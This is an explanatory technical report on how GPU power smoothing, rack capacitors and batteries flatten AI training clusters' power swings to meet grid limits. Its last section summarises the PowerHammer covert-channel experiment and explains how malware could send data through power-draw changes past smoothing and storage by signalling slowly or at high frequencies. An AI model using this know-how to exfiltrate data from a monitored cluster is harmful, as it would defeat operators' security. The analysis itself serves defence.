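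The sequence must also never repeat. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes a defense that disguised the images fed to an AI chip with a fixed rule. Attackers who retrained on the disguised images recovered much of what they had lost, and the researchers concluded that a lasting defense would have to be random or vary with the input. Das and colleagues generated their noise with a shift register, a simple circuit whose future output anyone can calculate from enough of its past output. A cluster would need a cryptographic random number generator, with its secret stored where training jobs can't read it.

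The largest drawback of shared noise is its effect on the electricity supply. In the example, the cluster's power would jump randomly by about a megawatt many times a second, the kind of swing GPU power smoothing is meant to reduce.

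## How does GPU power smoothing work, and why was it adopted?

NVIDIA built GPU power smoothing to protect the electricity grid, because a large training job's power draw can swing by tens of megawatts every few seconds. The feature limits how fast a GPU's power can ramp up or down and sets a minimum draw. On the GB200, a GPU's power draw can still vary by at least 20 percent of its rated power with smoothing on.

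### Why thousands of GPUs swing together

In each training iteration, every GPU runs its share of the data through the model and works out how the weights should change. The GPUs then combine their results, and none can start the next iteration until this exchange is complete. A GPU draws close to its TDP while it computes, but its power can fall close to idle during the exchange. Saving a copy of the model to storage also causes dips in power, though less often.

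In an ordinary data center, programs speed up and slow down at different times, so their power swings partly cancel, but in synchronous training the GPUs speed up and slow down together, so the swings add up. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives typical figures for NVIDIA's H100, which draws 700 watts at full load and about 100 when idle. The power supplies waste about a tenth of what they take in, so the 600-watt swing at the GPU becomes 667 watts at the grid. For 100,000 GPUs, that is 66.7 megawatts.

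Choukse and colleagues, from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, recorded the power draw of H100 racks during a large training job. Most of the variation was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 hertz, which is one swing every five seconds to three swings a second.

### What slow swings do to a grid

A grid tends to oscillate at certain natural frequencies, and small pushes in time with one of them can build up. Choukse and colleagues describe three ranges. Below about 1 hertz, generators in distant regions swing against each other through long transmission lines. From about 1 to 2.5 hertz, generators in the same or neighboring plants swing against each other. From about 7 to more than 100 hertz, the shaft that joins a turbine to its generator twists back and forth, which can eventually crack it.

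Most of the variation from training falls in the two lower frequency ranges. But a load that switches abruptly also contains weaker components at multiples of its basic frequency, and these can reach the range that affects shafts.

In January 2019, a similar power swing from a faulty generating unit in Florida set off an oscillation across the grid that continued until operators took the unit out of service. The unit drove the oscillation with about 200 megawatts, the amount 300,000 H100s would produce by the estimate above. The event caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that a larger load spread over several places could do more harm.

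Starting and stopping a job causes a different problem. According to NVIDIA, power plants can need from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and a sudden drop leaves them producing unused energy. NVIDIA's *Power and Thermals*, a tuning guide for the GB200, attributes failures at the utility, in transformers and in backup power supplies to large swings of this kind.

### Two ways to write a limit

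A utility can limit how power changes over time. Choukse and colleagues list maximum ramp-up and ramp-down rates, usually in megawatts per second, and a "dynamic range" within which power may change quickly without breaking those limits.

A ramp limit restricts fast swings much more than slow ones. Power that goes up and down at a frequency f can rise for only half of each cycle, so under a ramp limit r the largest possible swing is

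swing = r / (2 × f)

With a ramp limit of 2 megawatts per second, power can swing by at most 1 megawatt at 1 hertz but by 10 megawatts at 0.1 hertz. A site could therefore stay within the limit and still repeatedly vary its power draw at one of the grid's slow natural frequencies.

A utility may therefore also limit the share of the variation that falls within a band of frequencies. Choukse and colleagues give an example in which no more than 20 percent of the total harmonic energy may fall between 0.1 and 20 hertz. A percentage limits how the variation is distributed across frequencies but not how large it is, so a utility would probably want a limit in megawatts as well.

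ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has proposed a rule that combines the two approaches. Under the proposal, described in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026), a site's power may not vary by more than 10 megawatts from lowest to highest within any five seconds, counting only variation at frequencies between 0.1 and 55 hertz. To comply, the 100,000 H100s above would have to reduce their power swing by 85 percent.

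The 10-megawatt figure comes from the strength of generator shafts. In ERCOT's example, a shaft can endure a continuous twisting variation of 10 percent of its rated load, but oscillation can make the twisting ten times as large as the change in electrical power that causes it. The generator can therefore tolerate a continuous variation of only 1 percent in its output, or 1 megawatt for a 100-megawatt generator. In *Large Load Power Variation Requirement Consideration*, Zhang and Rose (2026) simulated swings of different sizes at points across the Texas grid and found that the number of affected generators rose steeply with the size of the swing. Their February version of the rule covered only repetitive swings, so it would have allowed an occasional larger step.

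A limit for each site may not be enough if one training job runs at several sites. In their presentation that April, *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement*, Zhang and Rose (2026) warned that the power swings of different sites could line up and add together. They also expected to need grid meters that take more than 30 samples per second. A meter has to take more than 110 samples per second to measure a 55-hertz component.

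### Do grid rules require smoothing yet?

In North America, few rules in force set numerical limits on changes in power draw, and they apply to the whole site rather than to its GPUs. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) compared the requirements of seven utilities and grid operators. Only Southern Company had a numerical ramp limit, which was 20 megawatts per minute in normal operation. The others mostly asked for ramp schedules, studies or coordination with their control centers.

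Regulators have since moved closer to binding limits. On May 4, 2026, NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, issued a Level 3 alert titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. It calls on grid companies to take "essential actions" to address the risks from large computing sites. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), the companies had to answer 33 questions by August 3 and should collect data, including ramp rates, from data centers.

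The alert sets no ramp limit for data centers. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* reported that NERC planned to write mandatory standards by the end of 2026, and that these could take effect in 2027 if federal regulators approved them. ERCOT's 10-megawatt limit was still a proposal in June 2026. Texas RE's *Large Load Development* also describes Texas work on "ride-through" rules, which cover whether a data center stays connected during a grid disturbance and wouldn't require it to smooth its power.

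NERC's guidance lists software, GPU power smoothing and rack energy storage as possible remedies for power fluctuations, according to *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026). Operators may have little choice but to use at least one of them. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) notes that in some areas, utilities may turn away new data centers that don't accept strict ramp limits.

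### The settings on a GB200

NVIDIA introduced the feature with the GB200. Each GPU follows a stored profile with four main settings.

| Setting | What it controls | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up rate | How fast power may rise when work starts | Watts per second |
| Ramp-down rate | How fast power may fall after work stops | Watts per second |
| Power floor | The lowest power allowed while the job runs | Percentage of the GPU's maximum |
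| Stop delay | How long the GPU stays at the floor, with no work, before ramping down | Milliseconds |

When a job starts, the GPU's power controller imposes a low power cap and raises it gradually, so the GPU can't jump to full power. Suppose an operator under Southern Company's limit of 20 megawatts per minute has 100,000 GPUs that each go from 100 to 700 watts, with the same losses as before. Site power would rise by 66.7 megawatts, which would take 200 seconds at that limit, so the operator would set each GPU's ramp-up rate to 3 watts per second.

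Once the job is running, the GPU's power can vary freely between the floor and its maximum. If the work needs less power than the floor, the GPU burns the difference. NVIDIA says that on the GB300, the next version, a software driver switches on a hardware "power burner" when it detects that the GPU's average power has dropped to idle levels. The burner switches off at once if work resumes. Otherwise, it lowers its power gradually at a rate the grid can accept.

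The stop delay determines which pauses the GPU treats as the end of the job. If iterations include a one-second exchange of results and the delay is five seconds, the GPU stays at the power floor through every exchange. With a half-second delay, it would start ramping down during each exchange and then have to ramp back up gradually, slowing the training. A very long delay wastes energy after the job has ended.

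NVIDIA's nvidia-smi manual lists the ramp rates in milliwatts per second, but NVIDIA's programming library takes them in watts per second. An operator who copied a number from the manual into the library would set a limit a thousand times too loose.

The manual also describes a secondary floor for periods when the GPU is busy. The GPU switches to the primary floor only when a moving average of its power falls below the secondary floor plus a set margin. For example, with a secondary floor of 300 watts and a margin of 100 watts, the primary floor applies once the average is below 400 watts. This presumably saves energy by allowing short dips, so a profile with a high primary floor may still allow deeper dips than an operator expects. The primary floor can also follow the GPU's recent average power instead of a fixed percentage, which would suit a job that never comes near maximum power.

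Using power smoothing wears out the circuit that drives it, and the manual lists a counter for the circuit's remaining life. Choukse and colleagues call the expected life reasonable compared with the five years a GPU typically stays in service, but say only real training will show how long the circuit lasts.

### The test with a 65 percent floor

Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on a GB200 server with the floor at 65 percent of TDP, using a program that switched the GPUs' power abruptly between levels in a square wave. They ran the same program from the start until the stop delay began, so the gradual rise at the beginning came from the smoothing, not the program. When the program stopped, the GPUs stayed at the floor for the set delay and then ramped down.

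The test shows that the GPUs follow their settings, but the program didn't resemble training. To see the effect on training, the researchers applied simulated smoothing, with a floor of 90 percent, to the power recording from the H100 racks, and the dips stopped at the floor. Neither test measured a real training job across a cluster with the feature on, so they don't show how well thousands of GPUs stay within their limits together.

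### Why a fifth of the power can still vary

The highest power floor on the GB200 is 90 percent of TDP. Even at that setting, a GPU's 50-millisecond peaks can exceed TDP, as long as its average over a second doesn't. An operator can limit these peaks, but only to 110 percent of TDP or more, so power can still vary by 20 percent of TDP under the tightest settings.

Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 100-megawatt job at a site where the utility allows power to vary within a range of 10 megawatts. The site would have to keep the variation to 10 percent, which GPU smoothing can't guarantee. The table shows the largest possible swing for GPUs with a combined TDP of 100 megawatts. The first row is for GPUs that idle at a seventh of TDP, as an H100 does.

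| Power floor | Swing up to TDP | Swing including short peaks at 110 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 megawatts | 96 megawatts |
| 65 percent | 35 megawatts | 45 megawatts |
| 90 percent | 10 megawatts | 20 megawatts |

The highest floor just meets the 10-megawatt limit if the short peaks never reach the grid. Power supplies usually absorb these peaks, though Choukse and colleagues say this depends on the system's design. Any that reach the grid would count under the Texas proposal, because a 50-millisecond pulse has much of its energy below 55 hertz.

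The example somewhat overstates the swing, because GPUs don't use all of a site's power. Engineers at Meta put the GPUs' share at more than 70 percent of a GB200 rack's power. At 70 percent, the GPUs in a 100-megawatt job could swing by 14 megawatts with the peaks and 7 without. But a limit set in megawatts gets harder to meet as sites grow. At a site with a gigawatt of GPUs, a 90 percent floor would still allow a swing of 100 megawatts, ten times the Texas limit.

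Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend using GPU smoothing mainly for the start and end of a job, with energy storage in the rack to absorb the swings in between. As a backstop, they want a system that checks the whole data center's power for dangerous frequencies, slows the GPUs if one appears, and disconnects equipment if slowing them doesn't help.

### Filling the dips with software

An operator can also raise a GPU's power during dips by giving it useless calculations. This works on GPUs without the smoothing feature and avoids the feature's 90 percent ceiling. Firefly, a program that Choukse and colleagues built, could raise a GPU's power to its TDP. They suggest combining a program like it with GPU smoothing where the hardware alone can't meet a utility's limit.

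Firefly checks the GPU's activity every millisecond and starts a series of filler matrix multiplications when activity falls below a set level. Waiting for the exchange of results to begin could be too late, because power drops when the calculations end, which may happen earlier. The GPU's most reliable power readings arrive every 100 milliseconds, which is too slow for smoothing swings at 20 hertz because the filler has to respond every 50 milliseconds.

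Stopping the filler is harder than starting it because the GPU's counters show total activity, not which program is responsible. Firefly therefore has to pause regularly to check whether the training has resumed. The filler and the training also share a GPU session, so if one crashes, the other can too, which is why Choukse and colleagues consider the built-in feature more reliable at scale.

Meta chose a simpler design for a 150-megawatt data center with about 83,000 GB200s, running the filler all the time. It considered starting the filler only when the training software signaled a pause, but this would have required extensive changes to that software. Its power monitoring was too slow to serve as the trigger (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*).

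Meta's filler sends a constant stream of calculations to the Tensor Cores, the parts of the GPU that multiply matrices. It keeps its data in the processor's registers, so it doesn't compete with the training for memory. It also times its own instructions. If they take longer than expected, the training is probably using the same part of the chip, so the filler stops using that part. Unlike Firefly, the filler doesn't need to pause and check.

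The filler alone draws nearly 800 watts per GPU. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the power pulses caused by training on a cluster that spanned a whole data center region. This is better evidence than the GB200 test because it comes from real training at full scale. The result is slightly surprising, because they had chosen a power limit of 1,020 watts per GPU, and a drop from that limit to 800 watts on every GPU would amount to about 18 megawatts. Perhaps the exchange of results uses enough power to make up the difference.

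Engineers turn on Meta's filler with a single setting in the job's software environment, so malware that can change the job's settings could probably turn it off. NVIDIA's built-in feature is better protected because changing it requires root access.

Some sites can reduce the swings without using extra energy. In *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, Zhu, Tian and Xu (2026) simulated a data center that ran many separate jobs and averaged about 15 megawatts. Delaying one job by half a second makes its 1-hertz swing cancel that of a similar job. Choosing start times this way cut the mean-square variation in power between 0.2 and 2 hertz by 74 percent, with an average wait of 2.2 seconds. Random delays cut it by 67 percent. This method can't help with a single job that fills the cluster, because all its GPUs have to stay synchronized.

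### NVIDIA's 2026 racks and other makers' chips

Power smoothing should carry over to NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which has 72 Rubin GPUs, is in full production. The main change it has announced is in the power supplies. *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin NVL72 at GTC Taipei 2026* (2026), a reprint of the company's announcement, advertises six times more energy storage for smoothing. The nvidia-smi manual now also lists a "state-of-charge" smoothing mode, which presumably lets the GPUs account for how full that storage is. Choukse and colleagues had asked for this kind of coordination in 2025.

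A buyer of another company's accelerators should ask whether they have a ramp limit and a power floor, who can change those settings, and how much power draw still varies at the highest floor. If the chips have no such settings, the operator can still use filler software written for them or smooth the power outside the chip.

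## How does energy storage in the rack flatten the power draw?

Capacitors or a battery in the rack charge while the GPUs draw less than their average power and discharge while they draw more, so the cable feeding the rack carries something closer to the average. Storing more energy lets the rack flatten slower swings. The capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 racks can flatten large swings only if the swings last a fraction of a second, while a battery can handle swings that last many seconds. Neither flattens the swings in the wires between the storage and the GPUs.

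### The capacitors in a GB300 rack

Several power shelves in a GB300 rack convert alternating current to direct current for the servers. NVIDIA and the manufacturer LITEON shrank the electronics in each power supply and filled about half of its volume with electrolytic capacitors, which hold 65 joules for each GPU in the rack. A charge controller fills the capacitors when the GPUs draw little power and empties them when the GPUs draw a lot, without sending any of the energy back to the utility.

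NVIDIA tested the new power supplies in a GB200 rack. With the old ones, the power drawn from the grid rose and fell with the rack's consumption. The new ones removed most of this variation, and peak demand on the grid was 30 percent lower while the rack trained Megatron, a large language model.

That reduction would be smaller for a job with longer power peaks. For a GPU that peaks at 1,000 watts, a 30 percent cut is 300 watts, which 65 joules can supply for about 0.2 seconds, so the peaks in NVIDIA's test were probably short.

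### How much energy does it take to flatten a swing?

Suppose a GPU's power switches back and forth between a high and a low level, spending equal time at each. The levels are P watts apart, and the cycle repeats f times per second. To hold the supply at the average, the store has to deliver P/2 watts during each high period, which lasts 1/(2f) seconds. The energy it needs is

E = P/2 × 1/(2f) = P/(4f)

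A 65-joule store can flatten a 1,000-watt swing only if the swing's frequency f is at least 1,000/(4 × 65), or about 3.8 hertz. Most of the variation that Choukse and colleagues recorded in H100 racks was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, so the GB300's capacitors couldn't completely flatten a 1,000-watt swing in that range.

They can still flatten smaller swings at lower frequencies. A store can remove a swing of up to 4fE watts, and an ideal controller can reduce a larger swing by that amount. The table includes NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks, which hold 400 joules per GPU.

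| Frequency | Energy needed to flatten 1,000 watts | Largest swing 65 joules can flatten | Largest swing 400 joules can flatten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 hertz | 5,000 joules | 13 watts | 80 watts |
| 0.2 hertz | 1,250 joules | 52 watts | 320 watts |
| 1 hertz | 250 joules | 260 watts | 1,600 watts |
| 5 hertz | 50 joules | 1,300 watts | 8,000 watts |

Cycles as slow as those in the first row do occur. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) shows a GPU power recording with a main cycle of about 20 seconds.

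Equal high and low periods require the most storage. If the GPU spends a fraction a of each cycle at low power, the store needs P × a × (1 − a)/f joules. Flattening a half-second, 1,000-watt dip every five seconds takes 450 joules, compared with 1,250 if the high and low periods were equal. Real capacitors must store somewhat more than this because they lose some energy and because their voltage drops as they empty, which makes the last of the charge hard to use.

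The Vera Rubin racks also let the GPUs monitor how full the capacitors are. According to NVIDIA, this flattens the power draw more efficiently, lowers peak current by up to 25 percent and removes the need for "massive battery packs" to protect against large power swings.

The capacitors can't do that last job alone. In performance projections, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin datasheet assumes 1,800 watts per GPU. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* puts a rack's idle power at around 30 percent of its maximum, so a full swing would be about 1,260 watts per GPU. If the GPUs suddenly stopped working, the capacitors' 400 joules per GPU would cover the drop for only a third of a second, and the power floor and burner would have to handle the rest. The same article recommends large batteries at the utility connection for the start and end of jobs.

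### EasyRider's filter and battery

Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, describe a power unit with enough storage for slow swings. They built it at Stanford University to go between a rack, or a row of racks, and the rest of the building's power system. It has three main parts:

- A passive filter, made of inductors and capacitors, weakens fast changes. Its cutoff is about 4 hertz. It cuts a 1,000-hertz variation by a factor of about 1,000 but does nothing to a 1-hertz one.
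- A voltage regulator keeps the rack's supply at a constant 400 volts.
- A battery absorbs or supplies the difference when the rack's power changes more slowly than the passive filter can handle.

An electronic circuit controls the battery's current according to this equation:

di_B/dt + β × i_B + di_R/dt = 0

Here i_R is the current the rack draws, and i_B is the current flowing into the battery, which is negative when the battery discharges. If the rack's current suddenly drops by 10 amps, the battery's current rises by 10 amps, so the grid current doesn't change at first. The battery's current then fades at a rate set by the constant β (beta), and the grid current gradually falls.

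The grid supplies both the rack and the battery, so its current is i_G = i_R + i_B. Adding the two rates of change and substituting from the control equation gives

di_G/dt = di_R/dt + di_B/dt = −β × i_B = β × (i_R − i_G)

Since the voltage is constant, the same relation holds for power:

dP_grid/dt = β × (P_rack − P_grid)

This model ignores losses and the passive filter. It is a first-order low-pass filter, so the power drawn from the grid always moves toward the rack's power, and it moves faster when the gap between them is larger.

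Jensen and colleagues set β to 0.1 per second. If a rack drops from 10 kilowatts to 2, the grid's power starts falling at 800 watts per second and covers 95 percent of the distance in 30 seconds. For a smooth, repeating swing at frequency f, the share that reaches the grid is

1 / √(1 + (2πf/β)²)

At 1 hertz, 1.6 percent of the variation reaches the grid, so a 1,000-watt swing at the rack becomes 16 watts. At 5 hertz, 0.32 percent gets through, or about 3 watts. The passive filter makes little difference at 5 hertz because that is just above its cutoff. Slower swings get through more easily, and at 0.05 hertz, 30 percent of the variation still reaches the grid.

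### How big a battery does this take?

If the rack's power drops by P watts and stays at the lower level, the battery absorbs P/β joules before its current fades to zero. With a drop of 1,000 watts and a β of 0.1, it absorbs 10,000 joules, about 150 times what a GB300 rack stores per GPU.

Even so, this is very little energy for a battery. If a 10-kilowatt rack loses 80 percent of its load, the battery absorbs 80,000 joules. The prototype's battery pack, rated at 74 amp-hours and about 100 volts, holds around 27 million. Jensen and colleagues made the pack larger than necessary, but any battery for this job must be large compared with the energy it exchanges, because it has to deliver or absorb almost the rack's full power at once.

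The spare capacity makes it easy to meet a stricter grid limit by lowering β. A 40-megawatt cluster whose power can drop by 80 percent would need a β of about 0.01 per second to stay within Southern Company's limit of 20 megawatts per minute. The storage needed per 10-kilowatt rack would rise to about 770,000 joules, still only 3 percent of the prototype's capacity.

Using so little of the capacity also helps the battery last. An aging model using power recorded from H100s predicted that the pack would take about 60 years to lose a fifth of its capacity. With deeper and more frequent swings, the prediction fell to about ten years.

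### How well did the prototype work?

Jensen and colleagues tested a 10-kilowatt prototype with a version of the H100 rack recording from Choukse and colleagues and with power measurements from training a small language model on two old Titan X GPUs. Grid power never changed by more than 10 percent of rated power per second. Variation above 2 hertz stayed below their chosen limit of one ten-thousandth on a scale relative to rated power.

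The same group gives the circuit design in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, published in September 2026. In one test, the prototype powered a programmable load, which imitates a rack by drawing whatever power the researchers choose. The measured grid power closely matched a simulation of a first-order low-pass filter with a β of 0.1, which is good evidence for the equation above.

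Nobody has yet shown that a full-size rack would behave the same way. NVIDIA's current racks draw more than 100 kilowatts, over ten times the prototype's rating. The researchers also calculated, rather than measured, the effect on a cluster, reasoning that if every rack follows the same linear equation, their total does too. In their example, a computing fault had cut a 40-megawatt cluster's power draw at 194 megawatts per second. They calculated that a filter on every rack would limit the change in power drawn from the grid to 2 megawatts per second.

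The battery responds quickly without software. Software only corrects the battery's charge, which drifts slowly because of losses and small errors in the circuit. Every five seconds, the software calculates a tiny correcting current. In one test, it brought the battery from 62 percent charge back to 50 percent in about 20 minutes. If the software failed, the filter would keep working until the battery became too full or too empty.

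In the prototype, a resistor and a capacitor set β (100 kilohms × 100 microfarads = 10 seconds, the inverse of 0.1 per second), so malware can't change it. Malware with root access may, however, be able to turn off GPU power smoothing. *Active Filter Design* suggests that a later version might use digital control so that one battery could provide both smoothing and backup power. β could then become a firmware setting, which an operator would need to protect like other firmware settings.

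### Should the store go in the server, rack, row or site?

Storage smooths the power only on the side facing the grid, so the wires between the storage and the GPUs still carry the full swings in the GPUs' power draw. NVIDIA designed the servers and internal wiring of the GB300 rack to tolerate these rapid changes. The busbar in the table is the metal bar that distributes power within a rack.

| Location of the store | Wires that stay unsmoothed | First smoothed wire on the way to the grid |
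|---|---|---|
| Inside the server | Those between the store and the GPUs | The server's connection to the busbar |
| In the rack's power shelf, as in the GB300 | The busbar and all wiring in the servers | The cable feeding the rack |
| At the head of a row | The above, plus the cables feeding each rack | The cable feeding the row |
| At the site's utility connection | All power wiring between the battery's connection and the GPUs | The line to the utility |

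The location of the storage matters as much as its size, because it can only hide changes in the GPUs' power draw from sensors placed between it and the grid. A battery that serves the whole site doesn't hide a rack's current from a clamp on that rack's cable. Storage in the rack doesn't affect a probe on a GPU's own power cable, like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used to recognize AI training. Moving the storage closer to the GPUs protects more of the wiring, but there is less room for it there.

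Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, compare storage at different levels. Capacitors on the chip respond within milliseconds or less but handle only watts to kilowatts. Storage in servers and racks handles kilowatts to tens of kilowatts over milliseconds to seconds. Large site batteries handle megawatts and can run for hours. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) concludes that no single level can cover every timescale, so a large site may need storage at more than one.

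A shared battery can be smaller than the combined rack batteries it replaces only if the racks' power swings partly cancel, which they don't in synchronous training. Jensen and colleagues also point out that a failure in a central battery could expose the grid to the whole site's swings, while a failed rack unit exposes it to only one rack's. This seems a fair objection to relying on a site battery alone, although they are promoting their own design.

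Many data centers already have batteries for power failures, but these don't normally smooth the power draw of training. In a slide presentation, Gerber (2026) describes today's rack batteries as "backup-only" and expects higher-voltage direct-current systems to let them respond to the grid as well. Some of these batteries sit in a "sidecar", a cabinet next to the rack. Power in the cable between the cabinet and the rack would still fluctuate if the smoothing happened there.

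An operator could use software to make rack batteries respond to changes in the GPUs' power. But Jensen and colleagues note that rack monitoring can take up to a second to detect a change, by which time most of the chance to smooth it has passed.

### Why do site batteries struggle with fast swings?

Site batteries are already in use. xAI chose Tesla's Megapack batteries for its Colossus data center in Memphis, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI training load fluctuations at gigawatt scale*. In *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing*, Lyu, Du and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that a battery of this general type can offset only 40 to 60 percent of the variation in power draw. They also cite one manufacturer's installation that achieved 70 percent.

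A major difficulty is the delay while a meter measures the data center's current and sends the reading to the battery's controller, which takes up to about 10 milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues simulated a 300-megawatt battery designed to cancel the changing part of the data center's alternating current. It removed the swings completely when there was no delay, but couldn't smooth them effectively with a delay of 9 to 11 milliseconds. A 60-hertz current goes through more than half a cycle in 10 milliseconds, so the battery's current was badly out of step with the one it was meant to cancel.

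They then added a predictor that estimates the present current from the delayed reading. This reduced the largest swing from 375 megawatts to 47 and the fastest ramp from 372 megawatts per second to 21. Variation fell by 95 percent between 0.1 and 5 hertz and by 68 percent between 5 and 10 hertz. But it grew by 24 percent between 10 and 30 hertz and almost tenfold between 30 and 60 hertz.

Delay explains part of this pattern. If a battery copies a power swing perfectly but τ (tau) seconds late, the share of the swing that remains is

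2 × sin(πfτ)

With a 10-millisecond delay, the battery leaves 6 percent of a 1-hertz swing and 31 percent of a 5-hertz swing. At about 17 hertz it no longer reduces the swing, and just above that it makes the swing larger. But delay alone can at most double a swing, so something else, perhaps the predictor, must have caused most of the tenfold growth. That growth matters little to the grid because only 0.02 percent of the original load's variation was between 30 and 60 hertz. In a second simulation, with a different training load, the battery reduced variation between 10 and 30 hertz by 77 percent, so the result at these frequencies depends heavily on the job.

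Batteries themselves can respond quickly. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the response time of lithium-ion storage systems at about 100 milliseconds and suggests supercapacitors, which charge and discharge faster, for quicker swings. But EasyRider's battery circuit, which measures the current locally, can respond to changes at up to roughly 10 kilohertz, so most of the delay in larger systems probably comes from measurement, communication and control.

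Combining the two kinds of storage works well in simulation. Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing*, modeled a site whose power varied between 75 and 160 megawatts. A 40-megawatt battery and a 20-megawatt supercapacitor kept the power drawn from the grid between 120 and 130 megawatts most of the time. Together they also cut a 20-megawatt swing at 0.5 hertz, the grid's natural frequency in the model, to less than 1 megawatt. However, the simulation used quarter-second steps, so it couldn't test swings faster than 2 hertz, where delay does the most harm.

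## Do power smoothing and rack storage suppress covert signals in the current draw?

Power smoothing and rack storage only partly suppress covert signals in the current draw. Rack storage can greatly weaken fast signals, but malware can get past it by signaling slowly. GPU power smoothing does much less, because it lets power vary freely above its floor and has no effect on the main processor, which sent the data in the best-known demonstration. These conclusions come from calculations, as neither the leak demonstration nor the engineering tests of smoothing and storage involved sending covert data through a rack with either feature.

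### How PowerHammer sent data through a power cable

In the 2018 power-line experiment PowerHammer, Guri and colleagues wrote a program that needed no administrator rights and made some of a processor's cores alternate between heavy work and idling. The computer's current rose and fell with the work, and a sensor clamped around the power cable picked up the changes. The sensor fed a laptop's audio input, which took 48,000 samples per second. Because a receiver needs two samples per cycle, it could follow signals up to 24 kilohertz.

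Background noise corrupted more than a quarter of the bits sent below 5 kilohertz, so the researchers used 5 to 24 kilohertz at the cable. At the building's electrical panel, the quietest band was 15 to 24 kilohertz.

| Sender and position of the clamp | Fastest rate with no errors | Faster rates, with share of wrong bits |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, own cable | 1,000 bits per second | None tested |
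| Server, own cable | 100 bits per second | 200 (1 percent), 333 (5 percent), 500 (26 percent) |
| Raspberry Pi, own cable | None | 5 (2 percent), 10 (5 percent), 20 (18 percent) |
| Desktop, building's panel | 3 bits per second | 5 (1 percent), 10 (4 percent) |

The often-quoted rate of 1,000 bits per second came from a desktop. The server, which is closer to what a cluster uses, transmitted 100 bits per second without errors. Above 12 kilohertz, the server's signal had about a thirtieth of the power of the desktop's signal.

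The signals were small. The desktop's strongest was more than 20 milliamps, or over 4 watts at 220 volts, and the current at the panel changed by only 0.15 milliamps. The rate was slower at the panel mainly because of noise from everything else on the same wiring. Distance had little effect, since indoor wiring weakens such signals by only about 10 decibels per kilometer.

Some conditions in a data center would make the attack harder. Inside a virtual machine, the program could send signals only up to about 7 kilohertz, because the software that runs the virtual machine kept interrupting it. Heavy calculations by other programs also caused many more errors. Training servers are rarely idle, so malware would have to compete with the training or hide inside it.

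Guri and colleagues considered four countermeasures:

- An operator can monitor the current for suspicious patterns, although finding a weak signal in noise is unreliable.
- Filters can block the signal, but most commercial ones target higher frequencies. A filter at the panel also leaves the computer's own cable exposed, so each outlet or power supply needs one.
- Random workloads can jam the signal at the cost of slowing the computer. A separate device that draws random power from the building's wiring avoids the slowdown, but it protects only the panel.
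- Security software can look for programs that switch the processor on and off. It would raise many false alarms, and malware could hide inside a trusted program.

Rack storage works like a filter designed for much slower changes than ordinary power-line filters handle, so it could cover frequencies they miss.

### Why GPU smoothing barely interferes

PowerHammer ran on the CPU, whose power GPU smoothing doesn't control. According to Choukse and colleagues, GPUs account for more than half of a GB200 server's provisioned power. The rest is still far more than the few watts PowerHammer needed to send its message from a desktop.

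Malware on the GPU is more restricted, although at least 20 percent of TDP remains available to it. For a GPU that idles at a seventh of TDP, a 90 percent floor reduces the largest swing from 86 to 10 percent of TDP, ignoring short peaks. This reduces the signal's power by a factor of about 73, but the maximum leak rate falls by less than a third if the signal was originally a million times as strong as the noise.

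The floor may also miss very short dips. The GB300's power burner responds to the GPU's average power. A program that switched between work and rest 10,000 times a second would keep that average about halfway between the working and resting levels, so the burner might never start. Choukse and colleagues expect the GB200's floor to switch on and off very quickly, but they don't say how quickly.

### Which frequencies does each system block?

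PowerHammer's signals were at much higher frequencies than those that cause problems for the grid. Its lowest usable frequency was 5,000 hertz, which is 250 times the 20-hertz top of the range in Choukse and colleagues' example of a utility limit.

The table compares systems at several frequencies. The EasyRider column shows how much of the rack's power variation reaches the grid side of Jensen and colleagues' battery unit. The first three entries in that column come from the filter equation in the previous section.

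| Signal frequency | GPU smoothing, 90 percent floor | GB300 capacitors | EasyRider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 hertz | Limits the swing to 10–20 percent of TDP until the stop delay ends | Can flatten a swing of 2.6 watts per GPU | 85 percent gets through |
| 1 hertz | Limits the swing to 10–20 percent of TDP | Can flatten 260 watts per GPU | 1.6 percent |
| 20 hertz | Limits the swing to 10–20 percent of TDP | Enough energy for any swing | Less than 0.1 percent |
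| 1,000 hertz | May miss short dips | Enough energy, if the controller is fast enough | At most about 0.1 percent |
| 5,000–24,000 hertz (PowerHammer) | May miss short dips | Enough energy, if the controller is fast enough | Probably 0.1 percent or less |

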